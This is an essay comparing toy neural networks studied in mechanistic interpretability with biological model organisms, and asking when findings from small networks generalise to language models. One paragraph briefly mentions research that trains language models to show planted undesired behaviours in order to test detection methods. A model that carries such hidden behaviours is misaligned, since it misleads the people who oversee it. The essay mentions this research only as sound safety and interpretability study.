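# Toy neural networks as concrete instances, compared with biological model organisms

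## Toy networks, model organisms and the claim that joins them

A toy neural network, or toy network, is a very small neural network that researchers train on a simple, usually synthetic task and study to learn about larger networks. The larger networks are usually large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which contain so many internal numbers that nobody can trace by hand what they all do. Toy networks are used mainly in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out what computations trained networks perform. Biologists work in a similar way when they study fruit flies or mice and apply the results to other species. A fly is an animal and a toy network is a neural network, so each belongs to the group it is used to study, unlike an equation about animals. Philosophers of biology have long argued about whether this kind of membership makes it safer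 to generalize from one case to another, but the same debate about neural networks has barely begun.

### Neural networks in brief

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another through a series of layers. In a typical layer, each unit, or neuron, multiplies every incoming number by a weight, sums the products, adds a constant (the bias) and passes the total through a simple non-linear function. The relevant one here is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A layer's outputs are called its activations.

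*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) says that neural networks "aren't built; they're grown". The programmer chooses the layout, the data and a loss function, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. The weights start out random, and gradient descent adjusts them. It uses calculus to find which direction to move each weight to lower the loss, moves every weight a little in that direction, and repeats the process thousands or millions of times. The programmer usually does not know how the finished network does its job.

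Interpretability researchers describe trained networks in terms of features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as a curve at a certain angle in a picture. It is often represented as a direction, a pattern of activity across many neurons that gets stronger as the property does. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. In 2020 a team at OpenAI under Chris Olah made three claims, which *a technical primer on mechanistic interpretability* summarises and calls speculative: features are the basic units of networks, weights connect features into circuits, and analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks. Anyone who studies a small network to understand a large one relies on the third claim, usually called universality.

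### Five features in two dimensions

Single neurons in language models often respond to several unrelated things, which makes the neurons hard to interpret. One possible explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, with some interference between them. To test whether networks can do this, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained a network to compress a long list of numbers into a shorter one and then reconstruct the original.

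The input $x$ has $n$ entries, one for each feature. An entry is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, so a high $S$ means that features are sparse, that is, rarely active. The hidden layer has only $m$ dimensions, with $m$ smaller than $n$:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

$W$ is a table with $m$ rows and $n$ columns. Its $i$-th column, $W_i$, is an arrow in the hidden space, the direction that stands for feature $i$. The network uses the same table turned on its side to recover the input, then adds a bias $b$ and applies ReLU. Training lowers the squared error, with each feature weighted by an importance $I_i$:

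$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

With $n = 5$ and $m = 2$, the table holds $2 \times 5 = 10$ weights and there are 5 biases, so gradient descent has 15 numbers to set. The values it reaches depend on sparsity. If the features are dense and differ in importance, the two most important ones get perpendicular arrows and the other three get none, which is also the best a network without ReLU could do. At 80% sparsity, four features fit, as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90%, all five fit, and their arrows point to the corners of a pentagon. When Elhage and colleagues made all five features equally important and active 5% of the time, the pentagon was regular.

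In a regular pentagon, each arrow lies 72 degrees from its two neighbours and 144 degrees from the other two. Suppose every arrow has length 1 and only feature 1 is on, at full strength. Before the bias and ReLU, the five outputs are the cosines of the angles from arrow 1: 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which is the correct output for features that are off. The two values of 0.31 are errors. A small negative bias reduces them, and slightly longer arrows make up for what the bias subtracts from the true signal. When two features are on together, their errors mix and recovery gets worse, so the scheme works well only if that seldom happens. Elhage and colleagues also define how much of a dimension each feature gets. They project every arrow, including the feature's own, onto that feature's direction and add up the squares of the projections. They then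 divide the squared length of the feature's own arrow by this total. For the regular pentagon with arrows of length 1, the total is 5/2, so each feature gets two-fifths of a dimension.

The pentagon is the best arrangement under those conditions, but with only two hidden dimensions, gradient descent often got stuck in worse ones. The team had to fit each network several times and keep the one with the lowest loss. Making one feature rarer gradually distorts the pentagon until that feature is about two and a half times rarer than the rest. At that point the best solution jumps to two opposite pairs, with the fifth feature dropped.

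For a still smaller case, two features in one dimension, Elhage and colleagues also wrote down a theory. There are three natural ways to set the two weights, which are to keep the first feature, keep the second, or store them as opposites. The team derived a formula for the loss of each and used it to predict which would have the lowest loss at every combination of sparsity and importance. They then trained ten networks per combination, discarded the worst, and compared the rest with the predictions. Both showed the same abrupt switch into superposition. They call the formula a "toy model of the toy model", a useful phrase because it distinguishes a trained network from the mathematics describing it, when both are often just called a "model".

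### Addition on circles

The other standard example is a larger network that performs an actual task. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to add modulo 113. This is like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours, so 100 plus 20 gives 7. A transformer first turns each input symbol into a list of numbers, called an embedding. An attention layer then moves information between positions in the input, a layer of ordinary neurons processes it, and a final step scores every possible answer. This network had embeddings of length 128, one attention layer with four heads, and one layer of 512 neurons, for a total of roughly 226,000 trainable numbers.

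The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of inputs. It soon got all of those right but did badly on the rest, as one would expect if it had memorised its examples. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed success grokking. Nanda and colleagues examined how the network added once it had learned to, and found that it used trigonometry.

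The embedding places each number on several circles at once. On the circle with frequency $k$, the number $a$ sits at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, and the network stores the cosine and sine of that angle. In the network that the team studied most closely, the frequencies in use were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Write $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for the angles of the two inputs on one of these circles. Attention and neurons combine them by the school identities for the sum of two angles:

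$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\,\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\,\sin\beta$$
$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\,\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\,\sin\beta$$

To score a candidate answer $c$, which sits at the angle $\gamma$ on the same circle, the final step computes

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta-\gamma) = \cos(\alpha+\beta)\,\cos\gamma + \sin(\alpha+\beta)\,\sin\gamma$$

and adds up the results for all frequencies. Each of these cosines reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ equals $a+b$ modulo 113.

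For the sum 100 plus 20, the number 100 sits 1,400/113 of a turn round the circle with frequency 14, which is twelve full turns and 44/113 of another. The number 20 sits at two full turns and 54/113. Adding the two fractions gives 98/113 of a turn, which is the position of the correct answer, 7, since 14 times 7 is 98. One circle is not enough, because the wrong answer 15 is right next to 7, at 97/113, and scores 0.998 there. The other circles scatter the numbers differently, so if all five count equally, 7 scores 5 in total and 15 only about 1.4.

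The evidence for this account is unusually good. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a single frequency explains more than 85% of the variation. A weighted sum of five cosines reproduces 95% of the variation in the final scores. The most telling evidence comes from ablations, in which the researchers delete part of the computation and measure the change in loss. Deleting any of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss markedly, while deleting everything except those five lowered it by 70%. Knowing the algorithm also let the researchers track how it developed during training. The network memorised answers for about 1,400 passes, then built up the trigonometric circuit until about pass 9,400, while accuracy on unseen pairs hardly changed. That accuracy rose only after weight decay, a training setting that penalises large weights, had removed the memorised answers.

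Later papers have continued to study both networks. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) uses the superposition network to test a method that splits a network into its mechanisms, because researchers know what the right split should be. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts how later researchers named the addition algorithm "Clock" and found that other training settings can produce a different mechanism for the same sum. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) extends the work to multiplication modulo 113, where the network converts the numbers to a kind of logarithm and adds those. With the version of the Fourier transform that suits multiplication, the frequencies are sparse, as they are for addition. Earlier analyses had found a dense jumble of frequencies because they used a less suitable mathematical tool, and the jumble had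 suggested a different and less readable algorithm.

### Model organisms in biology

An experimental organism is any organism that scientists use in experiments. A model organism is a species that researchers study intensively, intending the results to apply to many other species. Rabbits were experimental organisms when they served as pregnancy tests, which worked because rabbits react to human hormones, but nobody took them for models of human reproduction. Physiologists chose the squid because its giant nerve fibre makes electrical measurements easy. Biologists call such a species a Krogh organism, after the physiologist August Krogh, who advised picking whichever animal makes a given problem most convenient to study. Researchers do not usually standardise Krogh organisms or generalise from them. These examples come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026),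 by Michael Dietrich and Nedah Nemati, which adds that the boundary between model and experimental organisms is loose. The same species can be a model in one research context and not in another. Definitions also range from minimal ones, which count any organism that stands in for something else, to demanding ones, which also require standard strains, databases and a community to maintain them.

Biologists were using model organisms before they called them that. The Wistar Institute was standardising laboratory rats by 1906, and research on the fruit fly *Drosophila* helped to found genetics in the early twentieth century. For decades, however, fly researchers mostly compared their species with its close relatives. It became a model for more distant species only with the rise of molecular biology from the 1950s on.

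"Model organism" came into wide use with the genome projects of the 1990s. In 1990 two US government departments issued a report on the first five years of the Human Genome Project that listed five species: a bacterium, a yeast, the fruit fly, a roundworm and the mouse. Ten years later the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) drew up an official list of model organisms: the mouse, the rat, the fruit fly, the zebrafish, the frog *Xenopus*, the roundworm *C. elegans*, a social amoeba and budding yeast. The NIH added the plant *Arabidopsis* in 2001, and by 2007 it had also added the chicken, a mould, the water flea and a second yeast.

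All of these had some part or process that could stand in for a medically important one in humans. An internal NIH study found that applications for work on model organisms succeeded more often than NIH applications overall, and biologists soon proposed further species for the title. The list therefore reflects a judgement about biology and, to some degree, a decision about funding. Breeders have also removed much of the natural variation from laboratory strains so that experiments give the same result across laboratories. So being artificial does not by itself distinguish toy networks from laboratory flies.

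### An instance or a description

In most sciences, a toy model is a description of a phenomenon, not an instance of it. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) gives the usual definition: a highly idealised and extremely simple model of some natural or social phenomenon. An equation for the growth of a rabbit population is a typical case. We can learn about rabbits from the equation only if we specify that $N$ stands for the number of rabbits and show that real rabbits behave roughly as the equation describes.

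The argument is that a toy network needs no such translation, because its weights are actual weights set by gradient descent, not symbols for weights. In its strongest form, the claim is that interpretability researchers want to understand how networks trained by gradient descent compute, and a toy network is one of those networks rather than a description of them. On this view, a true finding about a toy network is already a true finding about the subject, and the only open question is how many other networks the finding holds for.

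This is a strong point. Elhage and colleagues write that, before 2022, they knew of no unambiguous demonstration that superposition of features occurs in neural networks, and a network with 15 trained parameters was enough to show that it can. A formula alone could not have shown this, because gradient descent might never find the solution that is optimal under the formula. The multiplication network also supports the point. Nobody designed its method of multiplying, and the people studying it could get that method wrong for a while and then correct themselves, as they could with a natural object.

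A toy network and a large language model are instances of the same thing only in the broad sense that both are neural networks trained by gradient descent. A network with 15 trainable numbers is not an instance of a large language model, just as a fruit fly is an animal but not a mammal. Two things can belong to the same broad class without either being informative about the other. Marbles and Jupiter are both roughly spherical, but examining marbles doesn't tell us what Jupiter is made of. The argument needs a kind, a class whose members share their properties for a common reason, so that learning about one can tell us about others. For networks, the obvious candidate for that reason is the way training works, but that part of the science is underdeveloped. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), interpretability researchers have mostly described which mechanisms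 trained networks contain, and have done much less to explain why those mechanisms form.

The superposition network is also partly a description, because its inputs stand for something else. Elhage and colleagues present them as the activations of an imagined larger network, and made them sparse, numerous and unequal in importance because they believe the features of real data are like that. The pentagon formed by the trained arrows is a discovery about a neural network, but the researchers stipulated that the third input is a "feature" in the sense that a detector for floppy ears is one. The addition network is less of a description, because its researchers treat the inputs as just the numbers to be added. But its task is further from what a language model does most of the time.

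Elhage and colleagues write that their toy models are simple ReLU networks, so it seems fair to say that neural networks show these properties in some regimes. This is the instance claim, and I don't dispute it. But they also write that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and they thought there was a good chance that the tidy geometry was at least partly peculiar to their toy models. Nanda and colleagues likewise cautioned that their analysis took a great deal of manual work and that their measures of progress fit small networks on one task.

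 The dispute is over the second half.

### Who has drawn the comparison

Interpretability researchers have made the biological comparison themselves. In a survey of the field's open problems, Sharkey and colleagues (2025) ask what the *Drosophila* of interpretability should be, meaning which network the whole field might usefully study together. In asking this, they assume that some network could serve interpretability as the fly has served biology.

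AI researchers already use the phrase "model organism" in another sense. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Fornasiere and colleagues, 2026) defines model organisms as language models that researchers train to show undesired or unnatural behaviours, to test whether interpretability methods can detect them. Such a model need not be small, and it is useful because of the fault its makers gave it, like a mouse bred to have a disease. A toy network in the sense used here has no planted fault, and researchers study what training produces in it without anyone designing it.

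Philosophers have written more about whether neural networks can be model organisms for animals and people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a sceptical answer. Laboratory animals belong to groups with a shared evolutionary history, which limits the species and traits to which a result may apply. Artificial networks share no such history with animals, so it is unclear what they would be models of. Hardalupas (2021) concludes that they are closer to Krogh organisms, which are useful for a narrow problem but a poor basis for generalising. This objection does not apply directly to generalising from a small network to a large one, because gradient descent produces both, even though neither descends from the other. The objection leaves open how far that similarity supports generalising.

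Philosophers appear to have published few papers in 2025 and 2026 for or against the comparison between toy networks and model organisms, though there is plenty of related work. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) argue that taking AI systems apart piece by piece fails to show how they work as a whole, and that safety requires understanding the whole. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compare interpretability with neuroscience and propose five principles for getting from local findings to mechanisms. They hold that establishing what a network's mechanisms reveal about the world requires evidence from outside interpretability. Work on toy networks depends on a different inference, from one network to another, and the best-developed arguments about that kind of inference are still those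 about flies, worms and mice.

Those arguments suggest four views of how much it matters that a toy network and a language model are both neural networks. The first, which comes from the debate about the materiality of experiments, is that inferring from one to the other is safer than inferring from an equation or a simulation, because the same causes are at work in both networks. The philosophers Arnon Levy and Adrian Currie treat model organisms as specimens. On their account, a toy network would be a sample of a wider class, and its results would extend as far as there is independent evidence that the class is uniform. Rachel Ankeny and Sabina Leonelli hold that an organism becomes a model through its representational scope and target and the research community that sustains it, so being a neural network would not be enough to make a toy network a model of others. The fourth view is that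 a toy network is a constructed model, because its maker stipulated the properties that matter, and that training it by gradient descent does not change this.

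## Whether sharing the same stuff makes an inference safer

The materiality view comes from a debate about computer simulation. Winsberg (2008), in *A tale of two methods*, illustrates the debate with two physicists who want to know how a pair of fluids interact at supersonic speeds. One sends shock waves through a tank of fluid containing gas bubbles. The other turns the equations of fluid dynamics into a computer program and runs it. Both vary the speeds and densities and end up with pictures of the flow. Many people still feel that the physicist with the tank has the better claim to have learned something about fluids.

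The philosopher Francesco Guala offered a reason for this in 2002, developing an idea of Herbert Simon's. As Winsberg reports it, the same material causes are at work in an experimental system and its target, whereas a simulation and its target share only an abstract form. Viscosity slows both the fluid in a physicist's tank and the fluid the physicist wants to learn about. A computer simulation of that fluid uses numbers that a programmer has chosen to stand for viscosity.

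If the causes are the same, the experimenter doesn't need to know how they work, which is the practical appeal of the view. To simulate how a patient responds to a new mixture of drugs, a programmer would have to write down how the liver handles each drug and how the drugs affect one another. In a trial, the volunteers' bodies process the drugs whether or not anyone understands how. *Experiments, simulations, and epistemic privilege* (Parke, 2014) rejects the materiality view as a general rule but accepts that it gives good advice about new drugs, because researchers know so little about how the drugs will act.

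### Surprise and confounding

Morgan (2005), in *Experiments versus models*, makes the best case that sharing the same stuff makes an inference safer. The paper compares two ways economists study markets, which are building mathematical models and letting people trade in a laboratory. Unlike the equations, the people in the laboratory are the same sort of thing as the buyers and sellers outside. Morgan borrows from the philosopher Rom Harré, who describes a laboratory colony of fruit flies as a domesticated version of a natural system. Harré thinks domestication allows strong inferences back to the wild, even though laboratory flies include mutants that would not survive there.

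Morgan then argues that experiments can teach researchers something that models cannot. A result surprises a researcher if she did not expect it but can explain it with her existing theory, and confounds her if that theory cannot explain it. An economist's model can surprise her because she seldom sees everything that follows from her assumptions, but she can trace any odd result back to them because she chose them. An experiment can also confound her, because the participants may act for reasons that nobody built into the experiment.

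Her example is a classroom market that the economist Edward Chamberlin described in 1948. He gave each buyer and seller a card with a limit price, chosen so that standard theory predicted a particular price and number of sales. The participants then bargained in pairs. They made more sales than the theory predicted, at a lower average price, and Chamberlin came to doubt that markets even tend towards equilibrium. He could get this result only because his rules left people free to bargain. If the rules determine what the participants do, Morgan calls their behaviour over-tamed, and the results can surprise but not confound the experimenter.

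It isn't obvious whether a toy network is more like the economist's model or Chamberlin's classroom. The researcher wrote the training program, generated the data and set the range of the random starting weights. If she reruns the program with the same random numbers, she should get the same network. In that sense, everything in the result traces back to what she put in, as with a mathematical model.

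A researcher who builds a toy network does not put in the solution. The network that Nanda and colleagues trained to add uses trigonometry that nobody wrote into it. More importantly, the training rule is how neural networks actually learn, not the researcher's assumption about how they learn. An absurd result from an economist's model may only mean that one of its assumptions about people is false, but any theory of training has to account for an odd result from gradient descent. Grokking is an example, because memorisation explains the addition network's early failures on unseen sums but not its later success.

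So results from a toy network can confound in Morgan's sense. She also describes how slowly experimenters accept such results. When people cooperated in laboratory games where theory predicted they wouldn't, economists first suspected the experiment's design. They accepted the cooperation as real only after it had persisted through many changes of design. The same caution makes sense for a result from a network trained once, with one set of random numbers.

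### What a neural network consists of

The materiality view depends on some shared material, so we have to say what a toy network and a language model have in common. The relevant shared material can't be the hardware. Both may run on the same type of chip, but so may a weather simulation, and nobody takes weather simulations as evidence about language models. In Winsberg's example, engineers use computers with silicon processors to simulate new silicon devices. The processor and the device share a material and some physical causes, but this is irrelevant to the inference because the simulation would run equally well on a gallium arsenide processor. Similarly, we can copy a trained network's weights to a different type of chip and get the same outputs, apart from small rounding differences.

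Even with the hardware set aside, a toy network is a real neural network rather than a simulation of one, because a neural network can exist in software. It is a mathematical function, and a computer that runs the network computes that function. When the addition network gives a correct answer, it has added two numbers, whereas a simulated storm only represents a storm and makes nothing wet. Training is also real, since the program that adjusts the weights carries out gradient descent rather than depicting it.

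It is therefore a mistake to dismiss a toy network as only a simulation of a network. But the same fact makes it hard to call its similarity to a language model "material". If the two turn out to work alike, they share a way of computing, which is a form under Guala's division. The contrast between matter and form therefore gives little guidance about neural networks. The view that sharing the same stuff makes an inference safer has to rest on the other part of Guala's phrase, the same causes, and there are a few places to look for them.

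Parke points out that if "the same stuff" meant the same basic constituents, almost every experiment in biology would qualify, because all organisms contain carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen, oxygen, phosphorus and sulphur. It is just as uninformative that all neural networks multiply and add. Larger shared parts are a more promising basis for comparison. The addition network is a transformer, like language models, while the superposition network is not. But even a shared architecture reveals little about the mechanism, because changing the training settings can change how a network computes the same modular sum.

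The training rule is a better candidate, because gradient descent causes the weights to have the values they have, both in a network with 15 trainable numbers and in a language model. If researchers find that it gets stuck at poor sets of weights, or that a penalty on large weights removes memorised answers, they have learned something about a process that also occurs in the language model. But the outcome of that process depends on the task, as the different methods for sums and products show. Language models learn mostly by predicting the next piece of a text, which is unlike either of those tasks.

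That leaves the learned weights, which produce a network's outputs once training has stopped. If a toy network and a language model shared the relevant learned structure, the inference from one to the other would be very safe. But the researcher is trying to find out whether they share it, so she can't assume that they do.

The analogy with the tank of fluid is imperfect because viscosity is still acting in both the tank and the target system when the physicist studies them. Gradient descent shapes both networks during training and then stops, so interpretability researchers study its product. A shared training rule is therefore good evidence for claims about training, but much weaker evidence for claims about the mechanism inside a particular finished network, which are the claims interpretability researchers most often want to make.

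### Objections to the materiality view

The philosopher Wendy Parker argued in 2009 that computer simulations are material experiments too. Her definition of an experiment, which Winsberg discusses, is an activity in which someone intervenes on a system and observes how its properties change. The physicist with the computer does this when she puts the machine into a starting state and watches what follows. If so, an experiment can't be better merely because it involves a material system. Parker holds that an inference from one system to another is justified when the two are alike in the respects that matter to the question, whatever they are made of. In one of her examples, a good computer simulation would give a better weather forecast than a small physical model of the atmosphere made of air and water.

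In *Are computer simulations experiments?*, Beisbart (2017) denies that they are. He requires an experimenter to intervene on a system and observe that same system, and to do both mainly to learn how it reacts. A cosmologist who simulates galaxy formation does not intervene on any galaxies, and Beisbart also denies that she is experimenting on the computer. Work on toy networks easily meets his conditions. For example, Nanda and colleagues intervened on a network through ablations and observed it to find out how it worked.

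Beisbart also holds that an inference to a different type of system is not part of the experiment, though it may be a further purpose for running it. If he is right, calling the work on toy networks experimental supports its conclusions about toy networks, but not the disputed inference from toy networks to a language model.

Winsberg makes a similar point about the tank. Suppose both physicists ultimately want to learn about the jets of gas that form when a black hole pulls gas in. The tank differs enormously from such a jet in scale and composition. Like the computer, it is a stand-in, and the physicist who uses it must argue that it is a good one. Either physicist could have the better-supported inference, depending on details such as how closely conditions in the tank match those in space and how crude the program's approximations are.

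Winsberg also objects that, on Guala's definition, people often couldn't tell whether they were doing an experiment. Galileo argued that a weight dropped from the mast of a moving ship lands at the foot of the mast, and that a weight dropped from a tower would likewise land at the tower's foot if the earth rotated. A critic who doubted that the same causes act on a moving ship and on a rotating planet would, by Guala's definition, have disagreed with Galileo over whether dropping the weight on the ship was an experiment or a simulation. Toy networks raise much the same problem. If a sceptic doubts that small and large networks owe their mechanisms to the same causes, telling her that shared causes make an inference safe doesn't remove her doubt.

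Winsberg proposes that experiments and simulations differ in the background knowledge that researchers use to defend them. The physicist with the computer relies on the theory of fluids, her physical intuition, and computational tricks that have worked before to build a model of the target system. The physicist with the tank can often rely instead on the belief that the tank and the target are the same kind of system. Research on toy networks uses both types of support. The belief that small and large networks are the same kind of system supports the claim that gradient descent behaves similarly in each. But Elhage and colleagues relied on a belief about the features of large networks when they chose sparse inputs, as a researcher building a simulation would.

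Parke shows why an experiment shouldn't be given a single grade for its material similarity. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski's group founded twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a single cell. After 10,000 generations, the mutation rate in three of them had risen a hundredfold. The cause was mutator alleles, gene variants that interfere with DNA repair. These had arisen by chance in cells that also carried a beneficial mutation, and they spread along with it. The biologists suggested that mutator alleles might spread the same way in wild *E. coli* and the related *Salmonella*.

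Lenski's group also used these populations to draw a conclusion about fossils. In one population, the average cell size stayed level for 300 generations, grew by more than a quarter over the next 100, and then levelled off for another 300. The group attributed the jumps to rare beneficial mutations that swept through the population, and proposed that such sweeps might explain sudden changes in the fossil record, provided that beneficial mutations were also rare in the wild and that useful variation had run out. This inference relies on conditions that could hold in almost any species, whereas the inference to *Salmonella*, drawn from the same bacteria, relies on a close biological relationship.

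The same split appears with toy networks. If someone infers from the addition network to another small transformer trained on the same sum, the inference rests largely on the close likeness between the two. She might also infer that a language model's abilities may build up gradually before they show in its test scores. That inference depends on whether the language model also has a slow process that improves its internal mechanism while something else hides the improvement, and details such as the circles and the number 113 have no bearing on it. She would need evidence that the language model meets those conditions, and the fact that both networks are transformers provides very little.

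Parke also disputes Morgan's claim about confounding. In one study with Avida, a program in which small pieces of self-copying code compete for computer memory, the researchers wanted a population that could not adapt. They ran a copy of every mutant in a separate test environment and deleted the mutants that did better there. The population kept adapting, and the researchers had to investigate why, even though they had written the rules themselves. The self-copying programs had evolved a way to detect the test's inputs and perform worse in response, so the researchers did not delete them.

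Parke grants material systems one likely advantage, in that they may contain hidden mechanisms at the lowest levels. Her example is Barbara McClintock's maize. While studying its mottled colours, McClintock discovered that genes can move from one place on a chromosome to another, which nobody had known. Toy networks can contain comparable hidden mechanisms, as the multiplication network did while researchers misunderstood its method. But Avida's programs contained a hidden mechanism too, so the capacity to confound researchers can't be what separates experiments from simulations.

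A confounding result from a toy network still differs from the one from Avida, because it is about gradient descent, which also produces the large networks. It therefore has some bearing on them from the start, though possibly not much. The Avida result is only about Avida, and whether bacteria evolve anything similar is a separate question.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013, revised February 2026), philosophers spent most of a quarter of a century arguing over whether simulations are closer to models or to experiments. Some now treat them as a type of scientific instrument, or as a method in their own right. However simulations are classified, there is still a question about when it is better to study an instance of something than to describe it.

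### Experiment without materiality

The philosopher Sherrilyn Roush accepts the case against materiality but still defends experiment. She compares experiment with simulation when all else is equal, including the question, the investigator's skill and the background knowledge. Her main example is the work of Hans Geiger and Ernest Marsden, who fired alpha particles (helium atoms without their electrons) at thin gold foil around 1909 and found that some bounced back. Physicists at the time did not know how positive charge was distributed inside an atom. To simulate the foil, someone would have had to guess a distribution and program it in, and the simulated scattering would have followed from that guess. Geiger and Marsden did not have to guess, because the gold already had the right distribution.

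On this account, an experiment is better than a simulation if two conditions hold. First, the answer depends on something unknown, and the experimenter can interpret her result without knowing what it is. Second, the sample and the target belong to a kind whose members share that unknown feature, and she has good reason to believe that they do. Physicists had excellent reason to believe this about gold atoms.

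Sharing a material is neither necessary nor sufficient for meeting the second condition. Tyres and balls can both be made of rubber but behave differently. A cube with sides as long as a round tube's diameter will not fit into the tube, whether the two are made of wood or plastic. The kind also doesn't have to be natural. Testers drive on a few tyres of one model and publish ratings for the whole model, which works because the manufacturer makes the tyres alike. A kind can be real but too broad. Humans are one kind, but their livers do not all respond to a drug in the same way, so researchers who want results for a narrower group, such as men aged 40 to 55, test the drug on that group.

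Toy networks meet the first of Roush's conditions well. A researcher can use a formula for the loss to predict what a network will do only if training finds the arrangement with the lowest loss, which it often fails to do. If she trains a network and observes what it does, she doesn't need to assume this, just as Geiger and Marsden didn't need to guess about the atom.

The second condition is much harder to meet. Networks from repeated runs of one training program are like tyres from one factory, though less uniform. A language model comes from a different training program that uses some of the same methods. Whether "networks trained by gradient descent" is a narrow enough kind depends on the finding. It probably is for the finding that gradient descent can settle on something other than the best solution, which requires only the training rule and a loss with more than one place where training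 can get stuck. It is far too broad for the finding that features sit at the corners of a pentagon, because that arrangement needs a two-dimensional hidden layer.

So only a narrower version of the materiality view holds. A trained toy network is better evidence than an equation when the question depends on an unknown fact about training and there is separate reason to think the large network resembles the toy one in that respect. Being made of the same stuff doesn't provide that reason, and a shared training rule at most makes it worth looking for one.

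### Causes that a small network lacks

An experiment can confound researchers because it contains causes that nobody put in, but it can't reveal anything about causes that are absent. Lenski's bacteria reproduce without sex, so they never shuffle genes between individuals. Parke explains that the mutator alleles could spread because nothing separated them from the beneficial mutations they had arisen alongside. These populations will not show what shuffling does, however long the experiment runs. The biologists therefore limited their conclusion about mutation rates to wild populations that also reproduce without sex.

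Toy networks lack much of what language models have. The addition network has a single attention layer, whereas language models have many, so it can't contain a mechanism in which one attention layer uses the results of an earlier one. The superposition network has no attention and only has to store and recover its features. Neither network has to fit thousands of different skills into the same weights. If any of these things affects the mechanisms inside a language model, studying a toy network won't reveal that, and the results will look just as clean despite the omission.

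Researchers choose a model for how easily they can study it as well as for its likeness to the target system. An interpretability researcher can often examine the language model she wants to understand directly, while an astrophysicist cannot do the same with a black hole. She trains a toy network anyway because she can follow what all of its weights do. Parke describes a similar choice in biology, where Thomas Keller and colleagues studied evolution at high mutation rates in a computer simulation that they acknowledged did not capture any real biological system. The fittest genotypes would have been far harder to identify and measure in live organisms, and their question did not require the extra realism.

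If a researcher knows that a toy network lacks a cause present in large networks, she can add it and check whether the earlier finding still holds. For example, she can add a second attention layer or make features tend to occur together. She can't do this for a cause she hasn't thought of, and more work on the same small network won't help her think of it. Evidence that nothing important is missing has to come from large networks.

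## The toy network as a specimen of a wider class

On the specimen view, a biologist who applies a finding about one organism to others needs evidence that the first is representative of the rest. Levy and Currie (2015), in *Model Organisms are not (Theoretical) Models*, call this inference an empirical extrapolation. They contrast it with theoretical modelling, in which a scientist builds a stand-in and matches its known features to the target's. The mathematician Vito Volterra built such a model in the 1920s to explain why predatory fish in the Adriatic had become relatively more common while the First World War kept fishing boats in port. In his equations, the prey population grew more slowly when there were more predators, and the predator population grew faster when there were more prey. He could apply the result to real fisheries because he knew that real predators and prey affected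 each other in the same way.

The geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan could not have justified his conclusions about heredity this way. He and his students caught their first flies on windowsills and in backyards, and they were still trying to find out how flies pass on their traits, so they had no list of features to compare with those of a cat. They still treated their findings as applying to moths, pigeons, cats, silkworms, rabbits and several plants. Levy and Currie stress that being a member of a class doesn't by itself justify generalizing to the other members. Biologists need a further reason, and Levy and Currie consider three: a direct check of the target, circumstantial evidence, and shared ancestry.

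A toy network looks more like Morgan's flies than Volterra's equations, because researchers have to study it to learn its mechanism. But Morgan's flies came from a wild population that he wanted to learn about, whereas nobody used networks with two hidden dimensions before researchers began training them for study. Levy and Currie also allow that scientists sometimes use a living organism as a constructed model, so an organism isn't always a specimen of a wider class.

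### Checking the target directly

When molecular geneticists find an interesting DNA sequence in one species, they often look for it in another and test whether it does the same thing there. Levy and Currie deny that this is modelling. The evidence about the second species comes from testing that species, and the finding in the first only guides the search.

Interpretability researchers can do the same. Someone who knows that the addition network places numbers on circles can look for circles in a language model's representation of numbers, then delete them and see whether its arithmetic gets worse. The toy network may have saved her years, since she might never have thought to look for cosines. But if a sceptic challenges her conclusion about the language model, she will cite the deletion experiment rather than the toy network.

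Interpretability researchers often don't need toy networks as specimens, because anyone who has a language model's weights can delete part of the model and run it again as often as they like. A toxicologist, by contrast, can't feed people a suspected carcinogen.

A direct check that starts from a toy network can still miss a mechanism that takes a slightly different form, much as researchers at first misread the multiplication network. The result also covers only the networks checked. A researcher who finds circles in one language model and concludes that language models in general use them is extrapolating again, with that model as the specimen.

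### Circumstantial evidence

Levy and Currie take their example of circumstantial evidence from research on the action potential, the brief electrical pulse that travels along a nerve fibre. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, working mainly on the squid's giant fibre, explained the pulse by changes in how easily sodium and potassium ions pass through the fibre's membrane. Earlier experiments had shown that changing the concentrations of sodium and potassium had similar effects on cells from cuttlefish, frogs, crustaceans, mammalian hearts and algae. This did not prove that all these cells worked like the squid's. Hodgkin and Huxley wrote only that the basic mechanism "may be the same" and that the values in their equations might differ between organisms.

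The inference needs both a detailed finding about one organism and a rough similarity across many. Levy and Currie call the squid a central model organism of neurophysiology, while the Stanford Encyclopedia lists it as a Krogh organism, one chosen because it is convenient for studying a particular problem. The two descriptions are compatible, because convenience explains only why biologists chose the squid. They could extend the result to frogs because somebody had done experiments on frogs.

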